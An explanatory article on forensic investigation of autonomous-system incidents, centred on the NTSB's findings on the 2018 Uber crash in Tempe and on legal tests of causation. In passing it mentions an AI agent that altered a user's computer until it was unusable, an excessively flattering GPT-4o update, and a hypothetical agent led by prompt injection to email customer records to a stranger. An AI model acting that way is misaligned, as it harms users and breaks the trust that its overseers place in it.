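# What forensic explanations of autonomous system incidents need to establish

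## What is a forensic explanation, and who needs one?

A forensic explanation is an account of a past incident that rests on evidence others can check and supports a finding about cause or responsibility. Investigators have long written such accounts of air crashes and derailments, and they now also have to write them about machines that select their own actions, such as automated driving systems and AI agents. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human continuously steering and braking. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting through tools such as a browser, a terminal or an account. A car driven by an ADS can hit a pedestrian, and Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention an agent with remote access to its user's computer that altered the system until the machine became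 unusable. After such an event, a safety board, a regulator, a court or the company that built the system may need to know what happened and why, and will act on the answer.

Developers and users also ask why a system failed, but they can accept a less precise explanation. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. Ezell and colleagues report that the company had only a hypothesis about the cause, which was that several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone had caused the problem in combination. OpenAI could still fix the problem without knowing which changes were responsible, because withdrawing the update removed them all. A user who wants reassurance needs even less precision, just a fair picture of how the system usually behaves.

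Neither account would be enough for someone who claims that a particular reply on a particular day harmed them. A forensic explanation concerns a single event, which may never recur in the same form. People with money or liberty at stake will dispute the evidence. Because a finding rests on the explanation, whoever writes it has to show which record supports each step and where support is lacking.

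### How inputs become actions, and where records can be made

An ADS runs through a cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supply raw measurements. Perception software picks out objects from those measurements, tracks each one and assigns it a class, such as car or pedestrian. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. A planner then selects a path and a speed, and a controller converts them into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Some of these stages are conventional code, and others are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

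A log is a time-stamped record that a system makes automatically of its inputs, states and actions. Engineers can place one at any boundary between the stages, and their choice determines what an investigator can later find out. A log of brake commands alone shows only that the car did not brake. The investigator also needs the list of detected objects to learn whether the software had registered a person in the road, and the planner's output to learn whether it had generated a braking manoeuvre and discarded it. Some newer systems merge several stages into one network, which leaves fewer intermediate points where engineers can record anything readable.

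An agent also works in a cycle, but a slower and less regular one. It is built around an AI model, usually a language model, that takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software called scaffolding assembles the model's inputs, runs its tool calls and filters its outputs. The scaffolding first joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request into one input. The model often writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then a request to use a tool, such as to open a page or run a command. The scaffolding carries out the request, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. This repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

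A trace is the ordered log of one such run, with its messages, tool calls and tool results. Here too, it matters where in the system the record is made. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that leaves a bug in place because some of the terminal's error messages never reached it. If the trace held only the model's outputs, this would look like poor reasoning. An investigator who could compare the terminal's full output with the input that reached the model would see that messages were lost in between, and would look for the fault in the scaffolding.

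### Five things to establish

A forensic explanation may have to establish what happened, why the system acted as it did, what would have prevented the harm, whether the law treats the system's act as a cause, and who is accountable. Few inquiries need to answer all of these questions, and evidence that is more than sufficient for one can be nearly useless for another.

Reconstruction means working out the sequence of events from logs, physical evidence and testimony. Everything else in the explanation depends on this sequence, so it should have the strongest support. An investigator can usually check one source against another, such as the car's log against a traffic camera and the marks on the road. Small timing errors matter because a car at 45 mph covers about 20 metres a second, so a half-second disagreement between two clocks changes its apparent position by about ten metres.

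Why the system acted as it did is harder to establish, because different causes often lead to the same action. Suppose an agent emails a customer's records to a stranger. A web page it visited may have contained hidden instructions (an attack called prompt injection), or the model may have misread an ambiguous request from its own user. The last line of the trace would be the same in both cases. An explanation that settles on one cause has to rule out the other for this run. Evidence that the model often follows hidden instructions makes prompt injection worth investigating, but it doesn't rule out a misread request.

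A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened had some fact been different. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so even excellent records can establish a counterfactual only as more or less likely, and careful investigators word it that way. After a test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that an attentive operator "would likely have had sufficient time" to avoid the crash or make it less severe (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). Every incident also has many true counterfactuals, most of them irrelevant, such as that the crash would not have happened if the victim had stayed at home. Investigators choose among them according to their purpose. A safety board looks for changes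 that somebody could make before the next accident, whereas a court looks for things that a defendant had a duty to do.

Whether the act counts as a cause in law depends on legal tests as well as facts. Courts most often start with whether the act was a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it, but they may require more. The legal question could therefore remain open even if perfect records settled the facts.

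Finally, establishing responsibility requires evidence that no machine records, such as who set the braking limits, who knew of the fault, and who could have stopped the release. Legislators can assign some of this responsibility in advance. Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each vehicle that the government authorises to drive itself must have a designated "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the statutory test of driving safely and legally. The regulator will then know which company to approach without first proving which engineer made the mistake. Compensation claims and criminal charges must still be proved separately.

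### Who investigates, and how sure they have to be

| Investigator | What the inquiry is for | How sure it has to be | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety board | Finding causes, so that similar accidents become rarer | No courtroom standard | Recommendations |
| Regulator | Deciding whether a vehicle or company may carry on | Whatever the statute sets, sometimes only suspicion | Suspension, new conditions, penalties |
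| Civil court | Deciding whether one party owes another compensation | More likely than not | Damages |
| Criminal court | Deciding guilt | Beyond reasonable doubt | Fine or prison |
| The company | Repairing the product, meeting reporting duties, preparing a defence | None that an outsider sets | A fix, an internal report |

The same evidence can meet the civil standard of proof but not the criminal one. If a brake log is missing two seconds of data, a civil court may still find it more likely than not that the system failed to brake, and award damages. In a criminal trial over the same crash, the gap may be enough to raise a reasonable doubt.

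Safety boards fall outside this scale. Section 831.4 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (NTSB, 2022) describes NTSB investigations as fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties, not conducted to determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame." They produce safety recommendations and one or more probable causes, the NTSB's formal findings of what brought the accident about. The section sets no standard of proof for a probable cause. The board can also name contributing factors, conditions that helped bring the accident about. In the Tempe report, these extended beyond the operator to the company, the pedestrian and a state agency, more parties than most lawsuits would cover.

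Congress reinforced the separation from liability in 49 USC 1154(b), which prohibits anyone from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from that accident. The usual argument for the bar is that companies and witnesses disclose more when the report cannot be used against them in a lawsuit. The statute's wording covers only civil damages, not criminal trials, and the NTSB's regulations, in part 835, leave courts free to admit investigators' factual reports, which are separate from the report in which the board states the probable cause. So an injured person's lawyers can often obtain the facts, but they have to rebuild the causal argument with their own experts.

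In exchange for staying out of questions of fault, the NTSB has powers that few litigants could match. It can subpoena evidence, including personal electronic devices, and it alone decides how and when anyone tests the evidence or extracts data from it. Its investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies, except when a crime is suspected, and those agencies may not take part in determining the probable cause. After at least ten days' notice, it can also publish a company's confidential commercial information if a key finding depends on it, which directly affects whether outsiders can check the account.

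The company whose product was involved usually holds the best evidence and has the most to lose from it. The NTSB addresses this by letting such companies join an investigation as parties. They supply technical staff, who cannot hold legal positions or represent claimants or insurers. A party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must tell the investigator in charge and hand over the findings. Investigations of agent incidents often have no equivalent arrangement. Outsiders have relied largely on public incident databases. Ezell and colleagues note that reporting to these is voluntary, so the entries usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's chain of thought. When outsiders lack this material, the company may be the only investigator able to test its own explanation.

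Regulators can act on less than a court or a safety board would want. Under section 8 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State may suspend a vehicle's authorisation on suspicion that it has committed a traffic infraction, provided an enquiry is to follow. To withdraw the authorisation against the company's wishes, the Secretary of State must be "satisfied" that a ground such as an infraction exists. The Secretary of State does not have to know why the vehicle did it in either case, although the Act also provides powers to investigate "whether, how or why".

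### Britain's no-blame inspectors

The same Act provides for a second kind of investigator, inspectors who will look into incidents involving authorised automated vehicles. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Section 61* says their main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm. Their purpose does not include establishing blame or liability. The drafters recognised that it is hard to give an honest account of causes without implying blame, so a report may contain findings from which a reader could infer blame, as long as the inspector expresses no opinion on it. An inspector will be able to interview a witness, even a criminal suspect, before the police do. American law settles by statute whether courts may admit such reports, while the British Act leaves this to later regulations.

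In December 2025, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a government call for evidence, described how the inspectors would work alongside the regulator that imposes sanctions. The inspectors will make non-binding recommendations. A data-sharing firewall will stop the regulator from obtaining their evidence, and the government expects each body to collect its own. This protects candour, but the two bodies may examine the same crash using different records and reach conflicting accounts.

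None of this is in operation yet. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, revised to 11 June 2026, still marks the Part 3 sections on the inspectors' purpose, powers and reports as not in force. Regulations that took effect in May 2026 brought in Part 5, on permits for passenger services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). The law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) puts full implementation in the second half of 2027.

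The inspectors would also have nothing to investigate if their powers began tomorrow, because their remit covers only authorised vehicles, and the government cannot authorise one until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament as transport minister that the statement would come before it in 2027. The regulator's framework for vehicles in use is not ready either. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, reported that in a debate on 25 November 2026 the minister Justin Madders was still describing what it will include.

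## What did investigators establish about the fatal Uber crash in Tempe?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018), hers was the first death involving a self-driving vehicle. The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system (ADS) that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was still developing. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

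The NTSB adopted its report twenty months after the crash. Its investigators had unusually good evidence: a complete ADS log, video of the operator's face, and data from a second set of recorders built by a different manufacturer. Uber also answered their questions. The resulting explanation is about as full as any produced for an automated system, although some of its findings are much better supported than others.

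### The last six seconds

Uber gave the investigators data covering the whole trip and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had registered. They used these to build a timeline, condensed here from the NTSB report. The software used the label "other" for objects it could not identify.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
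| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
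| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan fails, emergency begins, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator steers, which switches off the ADS |

The car was already slowing before the ADS registered an emergency, because a plan the ADS made 3.6 seconds before impact had it slow for a right turn at the next junction. The planner's output showed this. An investigator with only a speed log could easily have mistaken the slowing for a late reaction to Herzberg.

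Some details changed during the investigation. METRO Magazine reported the preliminary finding that the system determined emergency braking was needed 1.3 seconds before impact, which the final report changed to 1.2 seconds. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual paper from the investigation's public file, gave the system's first label for the pedestrian as "vehicle" in a table but "other" in the text. The final report used "vehicle". These corrections are small, but outsiders can see them only because the board published its working papers.

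### The design choices behind the delay

The ADS predicted where an object would go by combining a goal typical of its class with the object's recorded positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally have the goal of continuing along the lane. Whenever the ADS reclassified an object, it stopped using the earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each reclassification the ADS treated her as a new object and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for some history to build up, the ADS predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car, which would also have kept her out of its path.

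The NTSB does not say why Uber discarded an object's history when its label changed. The reason may have been that a changed label can mean the tracker has switched to a different object, which would make the earlier history misleading. The ADS had several seconds of positions showing sideways movement but did not use them. Uber later changed the software to keep the history.

Under a second rule, the software assigned a goal to pedestrians only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still use a person's observed speed to predict a crossing elsewhere, but only while it kept labelling that person as a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

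The investigation was weakest in explaining why the automated driving system (ADS) never classified the victim as a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the failure to the lack of a crosswalk and a design that did not account for jaywalkers. In another, it states that the ADS could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but could not assign them the goal of crossing the road. If the second passage is right, the crosswalk rule explains why the ADS mispredicted her path but not why it misclassified her. The analysis adds only that identifying objects is hard for any ADS. Investigators therefore established how the ADS classified her at each moment and which written rules turned those classifications into a wrong prediction, but not why it classified a woman with a bicycle as a car.

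Uber deliberately designed the last delay into the ADS. When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the system did not alert her to do so. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity), or a rate of change in braking (jerk) above 5 metres per second cubed. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it feared false alarms, which would have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

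After the one-second wait, the ADS would brake to its limit only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a collision less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Because of a communication delay, it is unclear from the log whether even the gentle slowdown began.

A rough estimate made for this report suggests that the one-second suppression of braking contributed less to Herzberg's death than it might seem. The recorded speeds put the car about 73 feet from the impact point when the emergency began. If the ADS had started braking then, within its own limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39, because the jerk limit allowed braking to build up only slowly. After the crash, Uber raised that limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which would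 have reduced the impact speed to the low twenties. The main failure came earlier, during the four seconds in which the ADS tracked her without predicting that she would cross.

The car also had Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these backups were deliberately disabled whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brake module could not rank competing commands. They had solved both problems by the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018.

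### Checking the log against other evidence

Nearly everything in the timeline came from Uber, the company under investigation. The main check on it was the control modules that Volvo had built into the car, which kept between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact. Investigators compared the overlapping records of the car's motion and found them consistent. Equipment from both companies therefore supports the speeds, but only Uber's recorded the labels and predicted paths. Volvo's collision-avoidance module added no evidence because the functions it monitored were off. Uber seems unlikely to have invented labels that reflect so badly on it, though a second recording would be stronger evidence that they are authentic.

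The evidence about the operator is better corroborated. Vasquez told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving and had been attending to the car's tablet, which operators used to note unusual events, just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash. Police obtained records from the streaming provider showing that her account had played a television programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The Los Angeles Times identified it as *The Voice*, on Hulu.

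Video from the inward-facing camera showed the operator taking a phone from a backpack and placing it low in the centre console before she set off. She looked down towards that spot for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she glanced there 23 times. Her final look began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds.

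No camera recorded the phone's screen during the drive because the bottom of the console was out of view, so the conclusion that the driver was watching the programme is an inference. A stream can play with nobody watching, and a driver can look down at something other than a phone. The inference is still strong, because the streaming record and the record of her looking down cover the same minutes, and the tablet log rules out her other explanation.

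Investigators had to test visibility physically because the video was misleading. In the forward-facing recordings, Herzberg appears only about 2 seconds before impact, as if out of total darkness. Four nights after the crash, Tempe police drove the same car towards the site at 5 mph while an officer of similar height, in dark clothes and holding a bicycle, stood in for her. The officer driving could see the stand-in from 637 feet. NTSB investigators at the test judged that the streetlights would have lit Herzberg's path well enough. Using a sight-line analysis, they also found that nothing blocked the operator's view from 5.6 seconds before impact onwards.

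The police test established that an operator could have seen Herzberg from far enough away to react, so the dark video does not excuse the operator. It could not establish when a driver at 44 mph would have noticed her, because the officer driving in the test knew that somebody would be standing there and approached very slowly.

### Would an attentive operator have had time?

The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of when the ADS first detected Herzberg, 350 feet ahead. But at that point the car was still finishing a curve and had not yet emerged from under an overpass, and drivers in a curve seldom scan beyond their own lane. The board therefore also considered a later starting point, 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car entered the straight 243 feet from the crash site. It calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9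 seconds of that point could also have stopped in time.

The following calculation is the author's own, based on the board's measurements. A car's stopping distance is its speed multiplied by the driver's reaction time, plus its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 44 mph, the car covers 64.5 feet per second. Police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or 29.6 feet per second squared, which gives a braking distance of about 70 feet. The assumed reaction times are 1.5 seconds for a fairly prompt driver and 2.5 seconds for a slow one.

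| Driver first notices Herzberg | Distance available | Needed with 1.5 s reaction | Needed with 2.5 s reaction | Longest reaction that still avoids impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the ADS detects her | 350 ft | 167 ft | 232 ft | 4.3 s |
| On entering the straight | 243 ft | 167 ft | 232 ft | 2.7 s |

Even the slow driver stops in time from either point, though with only 11 feet to spare from the second. These margins are almost a second longer than the NTSB's. The board seems to have subtracted the whole stopping time of 2.1 seconds from the time remaining (5.6 minus 2.1 gives 3.5). But a braking car covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time, so braking shortens the margin by only about half of the 2.1 seconds. If that is how the board got its figures, the simplification favoured the operator, and the finding against her is better supported than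 it appears from the published figures.

With weaker braking of 0.7 g, the slow-reacting driver who noticed Herzberg on entering the straight would still have been going about 15 mph on reaching her path, though Herzberg, still walking, might have been clear by then. The possibility of a slower impact is presumably why the board wrote that an attentive operator could "avoid the crash or mitigate the impact". Vasquez looked up about a second before impact, when the car was some 60 feet away and could not have stopped in time even if she had reacted instantly.

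Physics cannot show whether a person who has spent 19 minutes watching a car drive itself would react like someone who is driving. The NTSB reviewed decades of research on automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely the more reliably it works, and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. The board considered her distraction a typical effect of complacency that Uber should have expected and guarded against. In 2026 the NTSB also found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system.

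### What the disabled brakes might have done

Volvo simulated how its system would have responded had it been on. It kept the car's known position and speed and created 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. These changed her walking speed and crossing angle within a range based on the forward-facing video. In the simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and emergency braking began 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

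These results depend on the simulated sensors working perfectly and registering the pedestrian as a collision risk as soon as she came fully into view, at 50 metres. They also depend on each simulated pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. Volvo tested a spread of movements without estimating how likely each was, so 17 out of 20 does not mean she had an 85 per cent chance of survival.

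The NTSB report lists 43 mph as the highest speed at which the system could avoid or mitigate a collision with a pedestrian, and 28 mph as the most it could slow the car in such cases. The car was travelling slightly above 43 mph when braking would have begun, so slowing it to under 10 mph would have required a reduction of more than 30 mph. Volvo may have published conservative limits, but the report does not explain the discrepancy.

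Physical tests give the simulation some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 of the same year at the crash speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed markedly before hitting it. The European crash-testing programme Euro NCAP found that a related Volvo with the same generation of equipment could avoid a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. Based on this evidence, the NTSB concluded that the factory system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

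Uber ran a different experiment, feeding the sensor data from the crash into software from September 2018. It reported that the new version labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her crossing and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This is weaker evidence than Volvo's, partly because Uber had had six months to study the crash. The new version also contained changes besides those to tracking and braking, according to the NTSB's factual paper, so the result cannot show which change would have saved her.

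### Probable cause, and the findings no log could hold

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. Prosecutors later charged her, and people still dispute whether she was the right person to charge. The board listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that shape how an organisation handles risk. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing. The board's statement covers the software only indirectly, through Uber's failure to manage its limits.

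| Finding | Evidence from the car | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS tracked Herzberg but never predicted her path correctly | ADS log and sensor playback | Uber's account of the prediction rules |
| The design held back emergency braking | Timing in the ADS log | Uber's account of the rule and its purpose |
| The operator was distracted | Cabin video, tablet log | Streaming records, interview |
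| An attentive operator would likely have had time | Distances and speeds | Night-time visibility and braking tests |
| Drug use possibly impaired Herzberg's judgement | None | Blood tests |
| Uber's safety culture was inadequate | None | Policies, personnel files, interviews, company audits |
| Arizona's oversight was insufficient | None | Executive orders, comparison with other states |

Investigators drew their evidence on safety culture from documents and interviews. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* records that Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no separate operational safety department. The division banned hand-held phones while driving, and posters near the drivers' lounge repeated the ban, but it had no record that Vasquez had signed the phone policy. She had signed a general form stating that she had read the driver policies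 and would follow them, so the missing signature is better evidence of how Uber managed its drivers than of what she knew.

Supervisors could have watched the cabin video at any time, but they told investigators that they rarely did, and usually only after somebody reported a problem. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber could not supply records showing whether or when it had checked for phone use. Uber recorded only violations, so the missing records alone would not prove that nobody had checked, but the interviews indicate that checks were rare. Uber also knew that the risk was real, because in the eleven months to February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. During that period, in autumn 2017, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

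Uber taught its operators to expect jaywalkers and rehearsed such encounters with motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators, including Vasquez, told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet the software had no crossing goal to assign to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Investigators could find the missing prediction in the ADS log, but they needed the training material to establish that Uber had foreseen jaywalking.

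It is harder to prove how much Uber's safety culture contributed to this death than to establish the timeline, because nobody can test what would have happened under better management. The NTSB instead argued, convincingly, that supervisors could have discovered the phone use if they had regularly checked the video, and that a second person in the car could have noticed the hazard or reminded the operator of her job. Some of the other evidence bears more on Uber's general standards than on the crash. The company never tested Vasquez for drugs, even after the crash, when its own policy required it. The board cited this as a sign of poor safety culture but also found that impairment played no part. Without a toxicology result, that finding rests mainly on a police specialist who examined her at the scene and found no grounds for a test.

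Robert Sumwalt, then the board's chairman, emphasised the company's role when he presented the findings. He called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by a company that had not made safety its top priority (SiliconANGLE, 2019). The board likewise addressed its six recommendations to organisations rather than operators, namely the federal vehicle-safety regulator, the state of Arizona, the association of state motor vehicle administrators and Uber. Among other things, it asked for mandatory safety reports from companies that test on public roads and a state review of their plans before testing starts.

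## What must be shown for something to count as a cause in law?

A court deciding a claim over the Tempe crash would have to apply a legal test of causation, which the NTSB did not need when it named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Most legal systems divide this test into two stages. The court asks whether the defendant's conduct was in fact a cause of the harm and, if so, whether the harm falls within what the defendant should answer for. English, Commonwealth and American lawyers call these stages "cause in fact" and "proximate" or "legal" cause, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*.

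Lawyers dispute whether the second stage is about facts or policy, although the traditional names make both stages sound factual. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that this shared vocabulary has led courts to confuse the two stages. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise American law for judges, combined them for 75 years but now separates "factual causation" from "scope of liability". The distinction matters to investigators because they can use logs and tests to settle much of the first stage but only part of the second.

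### The but-for test

Courts usually decide cause in fact with the but-for test: if the harm would have happened anyway, the defendant's conduct was not a cause.

Whether conduct counts as a cause can depend on what the court imagines away. Wright and Puppe hold that it should be only the wrongful aspect of the conduct, not the conduct as a whole. Suppose a company tests a car without filing a safety report that the law requires, and the car hits a cyclist. The collision would not have happened without the test drive, but it probably would have happened if the company had filed the report and driven anyway. The failure to file therefore broke the law without causing the injury. Courts apply this refinement inconsistently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

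In Tempe, the operator's distraction and the software's failure to predict Herzberg's path would probably both pass the test, since an attentive operator or a correct prediction would likely have prevented her death. The one-second suppression of braking is more doubtful. Within Uber's braking limits, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph. A claimant who relied on the suppression alone would have to show that Herzberg would have survived the slower impact.

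Many of the failures in such a case are omissions, and Anglo-American law usually imposes no liability for failing to prevent harm unless the defendant had a duty to act, for example because they had created the danger. Uber's decision to disable Volvo's emergency braking is harder to classify. Courts often treat someone who stops a rescuer as having caused the harm, but they sometimes treat the removal of a safeguard as an omission. In that case, the claimant has to establish a duty as well.

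### Two causes that are each enough

Two fires start separately, merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The house would still have burned if only one of the fires had started, so under the but-for test neither was a cause. If two careless people had each lit one of the fires, neither would have to pay for the damage.

Few judges accept that result. When each of two wrongdoers did enough to cause the harm alone, Anglo-American courts hold both liable. When the other sufficient cause was natural, they nearly always hold the wrongdoer liable too. They agree less on the reasoning. Some ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" or a "material contribution", phrases that Wright and Puppe criticise as labels for a conclusion the court has not explained.

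In 1985, Richard Wright proposed a more exact test, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, building on work by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Ingeborg Puppe had developed much the same idea in German without knowing of their work. Under the NESS test, a condition counts as a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that were all actually present and together sufficient to produce the result, and if the set would not have been sufficient without it.

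For the first fire, the set contains that fire, a standing house, oxygen, dry fuel between the fire and the house, wind in the right direction, and no rain or fire crew able to stop the fire. Together, these conditions are enough to destroy the house. Without the first fire, the others would not be enough, so the first fire was a cause. The investigator does not have to include the second fire in this set, even though it also existed. A parallel set, with the second fire in place of the first, shows that the second fire was also a cause.

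If the first fire had destroyed the house before the second arrived, only the first would be a cause, because the second fire's sufficient set includes a standing house. The but-for test cannot distinguish this case from the original one, because neither fire passes it in either case. The NESS test also identifies causes too small to be sufficient alone. If three directors vote for a dangerous product and two votes would have carried the decision, each vote is a cause because it completes a sufficient set with one of the others.

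The test is harder to apply to an AI agent. Suppose that, when the agent emailed a customer's records to a stranger, the web page's hidden instructions and the user's ambiguous request would each have been enough to produce the email. Under NESS, both are causes provided that both actually contributed. An investigator may be able to tell from burn patterns which fire reached a house first. But the page and the request reached the model in a single input, and the trace may not show whether the model acted on both or only one. Language models also often choose their words partly at random, so the same input may produce the email in some runs and not in others. In that case, no set of recorded conditions guarantees the result, and the idea of a sufficient set applies only approximately.

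Wright and Puppe acknowledge that the test may be too complex for courts to apply directly in some cases, and that the information required to apply it is often missing. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, nevertheless reports that academics generally accept the test and that courts that know of it increasingly do too, though he is assessing his own idea.

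Judges are less willing to hold people liable when two omissions were each enough for the harm. For example, if a car's software never orders the brakes to engage and the brakes are also broken, repairing only one fault would change nothing. Courts in most such cases find neither party liable, even when both were at fault. In Tempe, by contrast, the operator and the software could each have stopped the car without the other, so each failure was a but-for cause. Investigators therefore need to find out whether each safeguard could have worked alone or depended on another.

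### Which consequences a defendant answers for

The second stage has no equally clear test. Judges say a harm must not be too remote, unforeseeable or coincidental, but the cases show that these terms do not all mean the same thing. Wright and Puppe identify three main limits. A defendant may escape liability if the harm would almost certainly have happened anyway through some innocent cause, if a highly unexpected event intervened, or if the harm did not come from the risk that made the conduct wrongful.

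An example illustrates the last of these. An automated taxi speeds past a school and, two minutes later, a falling tree hits the taxi and injures its passenger. The taxi would not yet have reached the tree at a lawful speed, so the speeding passes the but-for test. But speeding past a school is wrong because it endangers people on the road, and it does not make a falling tree more likely to hit anyone, so a court would probably reject the passenger's claim.

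Foreseeability limits liability less than it may seem to, because defendants must take their victims as they find them. If a delivery robot bumps into someone with unusually brittle bones, the company cannot reduce its liability by arguing that most people would only have been bruised.

A later act by another person can also break the chain of causation between the defendant and the harm, but only if that person acts voluntarily, independently of the defendant, and usually with intent or at least recklessness towards the harm. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. A company could therefore seldom escape liability by arguing that a safety operator had merely stopped paying attention, particularly if it had employed her to catch the system's mistakes.

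Someone who plants hidden instructions for an AI agent fits the description much better, because they act deliberately and for their own reasons. The agent's developer could argue that this attack broke the chain of causation. The injured person could reply that the developer was careless because it left the agent open to such attacks, so the harm came from the risk that made the design wrongful. Existing doctrine allows both arguments.

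### The European Commission's definition for incident reports

The definition of cause also matters outside court. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report serious incidents, including those where the system led to harm only indirectly. The European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance on 26 September 2025, announced on its web page *AI Act* (2025). The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* counts an incident or malfunction as a cause when "without it, the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred", or would probably not have occurred.

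This is the but-for test with a lower demand for certainty. The draft applies it to harm caused by a human decision that relied on an AI system's output. In one example, a physician relies on a system's incorrect analysis of a medical image, makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision, and harms the patient. In another, a lender refuses someone a loan because a credit scoring system wrongly flagged them as unreliable. The draft excludes harm from unexpected use or unexpected errors by the system's users. Harm caused by a doctor trusting a plausible but wrong reading is presumably still covered, since the draft's own medical example involves that kind of reliance.

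The medical example does not specify what "without it" means. An investigator could compare what happened with a world in which the system read the image correctly, or with one in which the doctor had no system. If the doctor would have missed the illness unaided, the malfunction is a cause on the first comparison but not on the second. In another of the draft's examples, the doctor would otherwise have identified the condition easily, so this difficulty does not arise.

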